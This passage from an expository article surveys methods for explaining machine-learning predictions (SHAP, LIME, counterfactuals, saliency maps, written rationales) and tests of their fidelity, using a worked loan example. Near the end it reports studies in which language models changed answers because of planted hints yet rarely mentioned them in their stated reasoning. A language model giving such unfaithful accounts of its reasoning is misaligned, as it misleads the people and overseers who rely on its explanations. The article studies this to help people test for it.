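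Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, an input that never changes v gets nothing, two inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, and an input's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. Many people choose SHAP because of this proof. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the proof settles little in practice, because it takes v as given and researchers define v in several ways, with very different results.

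The numbers are also easy to misread. A loan officer who sees "missed payment +20, high debt +15" might subtract each number from the total risk and conclude that the risk would be 25% without the debt and 20% without the missed payment, both too high for the bank to approve the loan. The model actually gives 15% and 10%, and the bank would approve the loan in either case. The formula has split the 20 points that come from having both problems together equally between the two inputs, so the officer cannot see that removing either problem removes all 20.

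Still, a caseworker with forty files to read can quickly see from a short ranked list which facts to check first. A clinician can compare the ranking with what they would expect from the patient's condition. The applicant learns what counted most against her, though she cannot work out from the ranking what to do.

### Who the applicant is compared with

The same prediction can have different correct Shapley values, depending on which applicant is chosen as the starting point. If that applicant has high debt only, the missed payment gets 30 points and the debt gets 0, since both applicants have high debt. If that applicant has a missed payment only, the missed payment gets 0 and the debt gets 25.

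Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that the person who wants the explanation should choose the comparison deliberately. They tested this on records from the lender Lending Club, using a high-income applicant with a 28% predicted risk of default. In a comparison with all applicants, her credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed about zero. In a comparison with only the applicants the model would accept, they contributed 2, 2 and 3 points. The number of recently opened accounts remained the largest factor, at 10 points in the first comparison and 11 in the second. An applicant who asks why she was refused probably wants the second comparison, because the first includes many people who were also refused.

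Software usually compares the case with a whole group. Merrick and Taly show that when the software replaces absent inputs with those of people in the group, the result is the average of the one-to-one comparisons. Suppose 70% of the bank's applicants have neither problem and 10% fall into each of the other three rows. The average predicted risk is 10%, the missed payment gets 17 points and the debt gets 13.

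An input's average share can hide large effects, because positive and negative shares can cancel out. In a model of hourly bicycle hire, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had a tiny average share, although it had the largest share of any input in over 60% of the individual comparisons. The averages can also be imprecise when the software compares the case with only a sample. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for the hour's share ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so it was unclear whether the hour had raised or lowered the prediction. With the full test set, the interval was 0 to 5.1.

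### How the absent inputs are filled in

To calculate v(S), the software needs the model's output with some inputs missing, but most models cannot run with blanks. If there is a single comparison applicant, the software can fill the blanks with her values. With a group, it has to choose which people's values to use.

To fill in a fact that has been left out, the method can pick people at random from all applicants, which gives the Shapley values of 17 and 13 above. Or it can pick only from people who share the facts already included, which is called conditional filling-in. In the bank's population, half of those with a missed payment also have high debt, compared with a fifth of all applicants. So when the missed payment is included and the debt is left out, the expected risk is 27.5% with conditional filling-in and 20% with random filling-in. The conditional Shapley values are 16.25 for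 the payment and 13.75 for the debt.

That difference is small, but it can become large when inputs are correlated. Suppose the file also records a late fee, paid by everyone who missed a payment and by nobody else. The model does not use it. With random filling-in, the fee gets 0 points. With conditional filling-in, the fee gives the same information as the missed payment, so the two get 8.3 points each and the debt gets 13.3. The officer would then see the fee listed as a reason for the refusal, even though it played no part in the model's calculation.

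Merrick and Taly give an example with worse consequences. A model for hiring furniture movers recommends every man and no women. In the applicant data, everyone who lifts well is a man. For a man who lifts well, conditional filling-in gives sex and lifting equal shares. Someone checking the model for discrimination would wrongly conclude that lifting mattered as much as sex.

Random filling-in has the opposite weakness, because it creates people who could not exist, such as an applicant with a missed payment and no late fee. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. The title of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) sums up the choice. Random filling-in suits a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, while conditional filling-in suits someone who wants to know how much learning each fact changes the prediction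 we should expect.

Conditional filling-in is also harder to carry out. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the necessary probabilities are usually unknown and have to be estimated. Estimating them only from exact matches in the training data can fail badly. If no other applicant has exactly this woman's income, debt or age, fixing any one of them leaves only her record. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every input then gets an equal share, whatever the model does. They also fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but conditional filling-in gave shares to the other seven as well. Counting near matches helped, but the shares then depended on how near a match had to be.

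*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, which is to fill the gaps using a causal model. A bank is unlikely to have such a model of borrowers' lives. The terms can also be confusing, because some researchers call random filling-in "interventional" and others use that word only for the causal version.

### The cost of an exact answer

An exact calculation needs v for every set of inputs. A model with n inputs has 2ⁿ sets, so two inputs need 4 values, ten need 1,024, twenty need 1,048,576 and thirty need more than one billion. If the software fills in the inputs missing from each set with values from 100 other applicants, explaining one prediction from a model with twenty inputs takes about 105 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard exact calculation as generally infeasible above about twenty inputs.

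So developers estimate the values. The simplest way is to average the results from a random sample of orders, but halving the error takes about four times as many orders. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead tries a sample of input sets and fits a weighted linear formula to the outputs. With twenty inputs, a set containing one input has almost 49,000 times the weight of a set containing ten. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) therefore favours nearly empty or nearly full sets, because these affect the Shapley values most.

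Some models allow shortcuts. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's share is its weight multiplied by its difference from the average. For boosted trees and random forests, TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to compute exact values. Sarpong and Commey explain that the computation grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every extra input. A bank that uses boosted trees can therefore explain each application with little computation, but it still has to choose how to fill in absent inputs, because TreeSHAP allows two ways of doing so.

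*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms that differ in how they remove inputs and how they estimate Shapley values. If a bank reports "SHAP values", readers also need to know which algorithm and comparison group it used.

### Imitating the model near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction with a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case by removing parts of it at random, and runs the complex model on each copy. It then fits a short linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The numbers in the formula are the explanation. The analyst limits how many inputs the formula may contain.

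The loan model has only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best linear formula is

predicted risk = 0 + 20 (if there is a missed payment) + 15 (if debt is high)

The 20 and 15 match the Shapley values measured from an applicant with neither problem, but the formula is 5 percentage points off in each of the four cases. For example, it gives this applicant a risk of 35%, while the model gives her 40%.

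LIME's formula is meant to hold only near the case, so the analyst has to decide how near. Ribeiro and colleagues weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the analyst sets. A small σ means that only very similar copies count. If D² is the number of inputs that differ, the loan model gives these results:

| Weight with one problem removed | Weight with both removed | Missed payment | High debt | Constant |
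|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 26 | 21 | −7.8 |
| almost 0 | far smaller still | 30 | 25 | −15 |

The formula in the last row is almost exactly right for anyone who differs from the applicant in at most one input. An officer who subtracts 25 points for the debt gets 15%, as the model does. But for an applicant with neither problem, it predicts a default risk of −15%. The narrow version is better for judging a single correction to this file, while the wide one gives a better rough picture of all four kinds of applicant. With real inputs, the analyst also has to decide whether $1,000 of debt is a bigger difference than six months in a job, and this can change the result as much as the choice between the narrow and wide versions.

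LIME works without access to the inside of the model, and it can describe a case in terms that the reader understands, even if the model uses different ones. For a text, LIME makes the altered copies by leaving out words. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can compare this short list with what they know about flu. On a laptop, explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

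The parts that the software removes have to suit the model. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no list of image patches could explain, because the tone covers the whole picture. The software also generates its copies at random, so two runs can produce different explanations, and an officer may not know which one to put in the file. Ribeiro and colleagues consider their method fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds that LIME explanations contain several kinds of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

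### Finding a change that reverses the decision

The software produces a counterfactual explanation by looking for a small change to the inputs that leads to a different decision. In the loan model, removing the debt lowers the risk to 15%, and removing the missed payment lowers it to 10%. Either change reverses the refusal, so there are two valid counterfactuals. Removing both would also reverse it, but that is a larger change than necessary.

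The software, or whoever configured it, has to select which counterfactual to show. If it selects the one with the lowest final risk, it will report the missed payment, which the applicant cannot undo. The debt counterfactual is more useful to her because she could pay off some debt. The loan officer may need the missed-payment counterfactual, since it shows that the refusal would be reversed if the missed payment turned out to be the bank's own error. The bank can show both when there are only two, but with forty inputs there may be hundreds, and the software needs a rule for comparing, say, $3,000 less debt with another year in the same job. Developers can also exclude changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger.

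Counterfactuals depend on the bank's cut-off, but attributions do not. If the bank refused loans at 12% instead of 20%, removing the debt would no longer be enough, although the Shapley values would stay the same. But an attribution can give an input no share even when changing it would reverse the decision. If the attribution is measured from an applicant with high debt only, the debt gets 0 points, and this woman might conclude that paying it off would be pointless, even though it would get her the loan.

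This makes the counterfactual the most direct of these explanations for an applicant who wants to know what to do next. However, it describes the model on the day of the refusal, and the bank may have replaced that model by the time she has paid off her debt. A clinician has to be more careful, because even if a lower value on a blood test would change a prediction of heart failure, a drug that lowers the value may not improve the heart.

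A related method, Anchors, searches for conditions that keep the prediction the same even if other inputs change. Haag describes it as the logical opposite of a counterfactual. For the loan, the anchor would be "if the applicant has missed a payment and has high debt, refuse". With two inputs, this repeats the whole file, but with forty it could show a caseworker which two or three facts were enough for the decision.

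### Marking the important parts of an image

Tools for X-rays and other pictures often show a saliency map, an overlay that marks the regions that most affected the output, because a list of shares for individual pixels would be unreadable. The basic method measures how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is called the gradient, and in a neural network it can be computed for every pixel at once.

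The loan model can show what a gradient leaves out. If each problem could be partly present, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model might be

risk = 5 + 10*m* + 5*d* + 20*m**d*

where *m* is the missed payment and *d* is the debt. This matches all four cases. For the applicant with both problems, the gradient is 30 for the payment and 25 for the debt, the same as in the narrowest LIME formula. For someone with neither problem, it is 10 and 5. A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a case.

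The Integrated Gradients method averages the gradient along a straight line from a comparison case to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two cases. It gives 20 and 15 when the comparison case is the applicant with neither problem, the same as the Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey use a similar two-input example to show that changing the comparison case changes the method's results, as it does for SHAP.

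With pictures, the comparison is often an all-black image. Any pixel that is already black then gets a share of zero because it matches the comparison. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a dark area can be a sign of a collapsed lung. Using a blurred copy of the picture as the comparison avoids this problem, but it gives low shares to areas that blurring hardly changes.

Grad-CAM, another popular method, uses a late layer of the network, which contains coarse maps of where the network has detected various patterns. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps together, keeps the positive values and stretches the result to the size of the picture. This produces a smooth patch of colour that is easier to read than scattered pixels, though it may mark only one of several similar objects. LIME can also produce an overlay by greying out patches of the picture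 and measuring the effect. This brings back the problem of filling in absent inputs, since a grey patch may itself be an unusual input for the network.

A clinician can see at once from the overlay whether the marked area is in the lung or at the edge of the film, but the overlay does not show what the network detected there. A mark over the heart could reflect an enlarged heart, a pacemaker or a shadow, and the clinician has to look at the image to decide which is most likely.

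### Showing similar past cases

An example-based explanation shows the user a few past cases similar to the new one, often with their outcomes. The software measures the distance between the new case and each past case, using either the original inputs or the numbers that a neural network computes from them, and shows the nearest. Clinicians are used to reasoning from past patients, and an image with a confirmed diagnosis lets them compare the cases themselves.

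Suppose the loan officer sees five past borrowers who had a missed payment and high debt. If the predicted risk of 40% is accurate, the most likely number of defaults among them is two, but there is an 8% chance that none defaulted and a 32% chance that three or more did. The officer could be reassured or alarmed, depending on which five the software picked. The default rate among all similar borrowers would be safer to rely on, though less vivid.

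The developers also decide what counts as similar. Two borrowers can match on both of the model's inputs and differ in everything else an officer would consider important, such as whether they have just lost a job. A distance based on a network's internal numbers more closely reflects how the model compares cases, but the officer may not see why the cases belong together. If the model advises rejection and the software picks only past cases with the same predicted result, the officer never sees a similar person whom the model would have approved, so has less reason to question the advice.

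Explaining a decision with past cases suits the applicant least, because the bank can hardly show her other customers' files, and knowing that some similar people failed to repay does not tell her what to change.

### Putting the reasons into words

A written rationale could describe the loan model better than any of the numbers above: "We would have approved this loan with only the missed payment or only the high debt. Together they put the risk at 40%, and our limit is 20%." This states the combined effect and the decision rule, and it implies both counterfactuals. Anyone can read it, including an applicant who has never seen a bar chart of risk factors.

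Developers can produce such a text in two main ways. In the first, software calculates an attribution or a counterfactual, and a language model turns the result into sentences. The text can then be no better than the calculation. An input of only "missed payment +20, high debt +15" doesn't show that either problem alone would have been acceptable, but the language model may write as if it did. The model may also leave out the comparison case, and "mainly because of the missed payment" is false when the comparison is with someone who also missed a payment.

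In the second procedure, the language model either gets the file and the prediction and writes reasons that fit them, or makes the prediction itself and explains it in the same answer. Nothing in this procedure ties the text to the calculation that produced the prediction. The text might say that the applicant "appears to have trouble managing her monthly budget", which is plausible, but a monthly budget is not among the inputs. A caseworker can check the text against the file for false statements, but finding out whether it describes the model takes a separate test.

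The first way is safer when the bank has to account for its decisions, because someone can compare each sentence with a number. The second way can use material that has no natural list of inputs, such as a doctor's letter, and can identify the sentence a clinician should reread.

### What heart specialists made of three formats

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart-care professionals, twelve of them cardiologists, three kinds of explanation for a prototype's prediction. The prototype used seven blood values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure would suddenly get worse. Each participant saw a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals and an anchor rule for the same patient, with a short introduction to each.

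Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, mostly because the coloured bars gave them a quick overview. Counterfactuals came second on average. Six people thought counterfactuals could help with choosing a treatment and four saw a use for them in training, but seven found them slow to read. Ten ranked the anchor last, and many said it showed them only what they already knew. These are opinions about one patient and a tool that nobody had used, so they cannot show which format leads to better decisions.

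The format people liked best was also the one they most often found unclear. Seven participants were unsure about some part of the SHAP chart, and one said he did not know what a SHAP value was. Six had trouble with the counterfactuals, and some read the separate scenarios as steps to carry out one after another. Someone who read the loan example this way would tell the applicant to pay off her debt and also wait for the missed payment to leave her record, when either would be enough.

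Several of the requests were about the comparison case. A nurse wanted the chart to include the normal range for each blood value. A cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little to him unless he knew how much it had risen for that patient. SHAP charts commonly start from the average of the training records, and in this project 95 of the 173 records came from patients whose heart failure had already worsened. Against that average, a dangerous blood value could get a small share because so many of the other patients had one too.

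## Checking that the explanation is true of the model

A loan officer who reads that the model refused an applicant mainly because of a missed payment will probably believe it, because missed payments are a familiar warning sign. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it looks right to the reader. It has fidelity only if it matches what the model computes, which the officer cannot judge by reading it. If a model has learned to give higher risk scores to people who apply after midnight, the officer will find a false explanation about debts more sensible than the accurate one, which will look absurd.

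Checking fidelity requires comparing the explanation with the model. The bank's developers can run the model as often as they like, on real and invented applicants, and different tests catch different errors.

### A good fit and a wrong decision

The simplest test is whether a surrogate gives the same outputs as the model it imitates. The table compares the loan model from the previous section, which refuses anyone at 20% or more, with LIME's wide and narrow formulas. The wide formula is fitted to all four cases equally, and the narrow one is fitted close to the applicant with both problems.

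| Applicant | Model | Wide formula | Narrow formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5%, approve | 0%, approve | −15%, approve |
| Missed payment only | 15%, approve | 20%, refuse | 15%, approve |
| High debt only | 10%, approve | 15%, approve | 10%, approve |
| Both problems | 40%, refuse | 35%, refuse | 40%, refuse |

A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the model's risks that the formula reproduces:

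R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average risk)

The average of the four risks is 17.5%, and the squared differences from it add up to 725. The wide formula is off by 5 points in every row, so its squared errors add up to 100 and its R² is 0.86. Despite this high R², the formula refuses the applicant with only a missed payment, whom the model approves, so its decision differs from the model's in one case out of four.

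The narrow formula gets all four decisions right, although its R² is only 0.45. Its one error is large, at 20 points, but the bank would approve that applicant anyway. If the officer cares about decisions, the developers have to measure how often the formula and the model agree on them.

The result also depends on the mix of applicants tested. If 70% have neither problem and 10% fall into each of the other rows, the wide formula matches the model's decision for 90% of applicants, while its R² drops to 0.77. But the model approves half of the applicants the formula refuses. Rudin uses the same 90% figure in her case against post-hoc explanations. She argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that a reader who cannot tell which explanations are wrong has reason to distrust them all. In this example the bank could tell, because it can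 run the model and the formula on every application and withhold the explanation whenever the two decisions differ.

An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. It fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A formula containing race could then imitate the scores quite well without describing how COMPAS computes them. Her objection does not show that COMPAS is fair, because a score that ignores race can still treat black defendants worse.

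### Changing the inputs that the explanation names

The same error can occur at the bank. Suppose again that everyone who missed a payment also paid a late fee, which the model does not use. A formula that gives 20 points for the fee instead of the missed payment fits every real applicant just as well. A developer can find the mistake by deleting the fee from the applicant's record and rerunning the model. The predicted risk stays at 40%, so the fee did not contribute to it.

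The opposite result, in which an input with no share moves the output, can occur even when the explanation is true. When the applicant is compared with one who has high debt only, the debt's share of zero is a correct Shapley value, even though removing the debt reverses the refusal. The developers therefore have to decide what an explanation is meant to show before they can test it.

Changing one input at a time can mislead developers. If a model refuses anyone with either of two problems, removing one problem from an applicant who has both does not change the decision, although each problem is enough for a refusal. Developers can avoid this by also changing inputs in groups. Unrealistic records, such as one with a missed payment and no late fee, are harder to avoid.

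*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) mentions a test called Remove and Retrain, in which developers retrain the model without the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall. This avoids unrealistic records, but it tests a new model instead of the one in use, and accuracy may not fall even when the ranking is right, because correlated inputs can replace the missing ones. The test also requires access to the training process, which a bank that buys its model from a supplier may not have.

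### Running the explanation again

When a method relies on random samples, developers can run it several times on the same applicant and see whether the ranking stays the same. Even with the loan model's two inputs, software that averages 25 random orders would rank the debt above the missed payment in about 11% of runs, although the debt's true share is 15 and the missed payment's is 20. With 100 orders, this would happen in fewer than 1% of runs.

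Sarpong and Commey point out that Kernel SHAP can lose some of the guarantees of exact Shapley values because it uses a limited sample. For example, an input's share can fall by chance even when the model changes so that the input contributes more, which violates the guarantee called consistency.

Developers can also change the applicant's data slightly, for example by changing income by $10, and check whether the explanation changes much more than the prediction. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that SHAP guarantees this kind of stability only under restrictive conditions, including a smooth model. Boosted trees do not meet these conditions because their predictions jump at thresholds, and their TreeSHAP values jump too. A jump in the explanation is most suspicious when the prediction has hardly changed.

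The same paper faults SHAP because it can give two inputs different values even when one is a copy of the other. This criticism is debatable. The late fee copies the missed payment exactly, but the model uses only the missed payment, so a SHAP value of zero for the fee is true of the model.

Retraining the model is a harsher test. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. The proof assumes that equally good models can rank two correlated inputs in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one model to the next. In simulations with two inputs of equal effect, the order flipped about half the time. When the effects differed slightly, it still flipped in 48% of cases with ordinary SHAP and 34% with a setting meant to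 account for causal structure, though the paper warns that the software only approximates the second method. A bank can avoid the problem by giving up completeness and reporting the two inputs as tied.

An explanation can be stable without being true of the model. For example, a program could print "missed payment" for every refusal, whatever the model had computed.

### When methods disagree

If two methods give different reasons for the same refusal, the officer needs to know which to believe. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain a prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. Most counted it as a disagreement if the top inputs, their order or their direction differed, but 24 of the 25 thought the scores given to inputs could not be compared between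 methods. One had seen two explanations for the same loan, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal and one in which it counted against.

The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the inputs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For a neural network fitted to COMPAS records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants. The methods disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty inputs each. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when they ranked large patches, while two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

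Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient agreed consistently with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case. Both measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input's value. Both depend on how far the input is from a comparison value, often zero. If an applicant has no savings and the comparison value is zero, these two methods give savings a share of zero, even if saving would greatly reduce her predicted risk. The plain gradient could rank savings first, and both results would be correct.

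Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two differed. In about a third of the answers, people preferred a method because of its theory or because it was more recent, and in another third they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition favour plausible explanations, and they would reject an accurate one about the midnight applications. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measures such as fidelity. The paper reports that 86% either used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but this figure seems to come from 12 of these 14 people, so it is a very rough estimate.

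*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. A bank that tried this would have to check how much accuracy the model lost. It would also have to keep testing the explanations' fidelity to the model, because two methods that fill in missing inputs in the same unrealistic way can give the same false explanation. A model's owner can also make explanations look harmless, so an auditor should not rely only on explanations the owner supplies.

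### Randomising the model

People often judge saliency maps by eye, and a map that outlines a bird looks convincing whether or not the network used the outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend at all on what the network has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a saliency map that explained what it had learned should have changed completely.

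The maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same throughout. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also stayed almost the same.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, but the signs of the pixels' shares were scrambled. When the researchers took signs into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Someone looking at the map would probably have missed this, because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture's difference from an all-black image, so the picture shows through even when the gradient is noise.

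A second test used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. On new pictures, these networks did no better than guessing. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

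A bank can adapt the second test to boosted trees, which have no network weights to randomise. The developers shuffle the records of who repaid, retrain the model and explain the same applications again. If the explanations barely change, they cannot describe what the original model learned about repayment.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the pictures as well as the method. If a picture contains a single object, almost any map marks it, even for a random network. The paper used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation marked the correct object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient.

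This weakens the case for rejecting Guided Backpropagation altogether, but a developer who saw the same map before and after randomising the weights of a hospital's own network would still have good reason not to use the method there. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights, which it can still describe badly. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, although one of its two correlation measures was higher than the other.

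### What an attribution cannot reveal

An attribution can pass all these tests and still not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers users who want to know how a small change in one input from its present value would affect the output. An applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would lower her risk, and a developer might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

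Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share depends only on that input's effect.

A model whose only input is debt shows the problem with completeness. Suppose an applicant owes $10,000, her predicted risk is 25%, and the comparison group's average is 10%. Completeness requires her debt to get the full 15-point difference. Two models could both predict 25% at $10,000 and average 10% over the comparison group, but around $10,000 the predicted risk could rise with debt in one and fall in the other. Her debt gets 15 points in both, so she cannot tell from this number whether paying off $500 would lower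 her predicted risk.

The theorem generalises the example. Suppose the user has a rule for drawing conclusions from the attribution, such as "a positive share means that the risk rises with this input". Let sensitivity be the lowest rate at which the rule detects the behaviour in question across all the models that have it, and let specificity be the lowest rate at which it correctly reports the alternative across all the models that behave that way instead. Then

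specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, and no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the comparison group includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and quite differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and SHAP describes them correctly. The theorem shows that the officer needs to know something else about the model before drawing this kind of conclusion from its SHAP values. Because it is about the worst case, it does not show that the values for a particular bank's model are misleading.

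Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often the methods fail in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular, and chose 20 test cases per dataset. They found the right answers by varying one input at a time and running the network on each altered case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at finding the direction in which to change an input and at finding which inputs the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The experiments used only neural networks, so a bank that uses boosted trees would have to run its own tests.

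They suggest testing the model directly. If the applicant wants to know what $500 less debt would do, the bank can change the debt and rerun the model. Checking a range of values takes more runs. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, their formula implies that five random trials would detect a given sensitivity to one input about 92% of the time. For ten inputs that may act together, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% would take roughly 20,000 trials. Direct testing therefore takes few runs when someone has a particular change in mind, but can take thousands when nobody knows which changes matter.

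### Shapley values that mislead, and a correction

Another group of researchers argues that SHAP can mislead even about which input decided the prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two yes/no inputs, here called A and B:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

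The case to explain is the last row. When A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is, so A alone determines the prediction. Yet A's SHAP value is 0 and B's is 0.25.

The calculation treats the four rows as equally common, which makes the average output 0.75. If A comes first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1. If B comes first, it rises to 1.25, and adding A then lowers it to 1. The two effects of A, +0.25 and −0.25, average to 0. B raises the expected output by 0.5 when it comes first and changes nothing when it comes second, so its average effect is 0.25.

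These numbers correctly describe how the expected output changes as someone learns the inputs in a random order. But they mislead a reader who takes the zero to mean that A did not matter, as many readers would. The example proves that this can happen, but it was built to show that, so it is not evidence of how often a real credit model behaves this way.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to v, the function that gives the value of each set of inputs, and keeps Shapley's formula. In one corrected version, v is 1 if fixing the inputs in the set guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A then correctly gets a share of 1 and B gets 0.

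The corrected scores also miss some differences between models. In the loan model, only the missed payment and the high debt together guarantee a refusal, so each gets ½. In a model that refused anyone with either problem, each would also get ½ for an applicant who had both. But she could get the loan by paying off her debt in the first model and not in the second.

Computation is another concern, because *Towards trustable SHAP scores* finds that its replacements for v are at least as hard to compute as the original. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) offers nuSHAP, a tool that estimates corrected scores, and describes it as efficient in practice. The paper's definitions assume that the inputs are independent and that all their values are equally likely, which is rarely true of loan applicants.

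*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that corrected scores are the same for any two classifiers that always make the same predictions. The applicant therefore won't get different reasons just because a programmer wrote the same tree in another form. It also means that the scores describe how the model's predictions depend on its inputs, but not the steps the model takes to compute them.

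### Testing written rationales

A written rationale is harder to check because it contains no numbers to compare with the model's output. Researchers therefore add something to the input that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention the addition.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, checked the reasoning that language models wrote out before answering multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The models often switched to the answer the prompt favoured, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. Their reasoning supported the new answer with arguments about the question and hardly ever mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

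*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports a similar test by the AI company Anthropic on models trained to reason at length. The researchers inserted hints, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. In cases where the model changed its answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

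Developers have since replaced these models, and the explanations from newer ones may include such influences more or less often, so a bank has to repeat the test on the model it plans to use. It could add a colleague's remark that the applicant "seemed unreliable" to a sample of files, then count how often the recommendation changes and how often the remark appears in the rationale. If the remark changes the recommendation but doesn't appear in the rationale, the rationale is incomplete. Even if the remark does appear, the other reasons given could be false.

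When a language model only writes reasons for another model's prediction, developers can run an even easier test by changing "refuse" to "approve" in the language model's input and keeping the file the same. If it then argues just as confidently for approval, its rationales show that someone could defend the prediction from the file, but they are not evidence of how the credit model reached it.

### Whether a post-hoc explanation must be wrong

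Rudin argues that a perfect explanation could replace the model, so every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. This is convincing for a surrogate for the whole model. For example, the wide loan formula is simpler than the model because it leaves out the combined effect of the two problems, and the same omission leads it to refuse an applicant whom the model approves.

The argument is less convincing for an explanation that answers one stated question. "Without the high debt, the model would give this applicant a risk of 15%" is exactly true, and the bank can confirm it by running the model once. This explanation could not replace the model, because it covers only one change to one applicant's file. Bilodeau and colleagues prove something similar for the plain gradient, which reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input but may give the wrong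 answer for a larger one.

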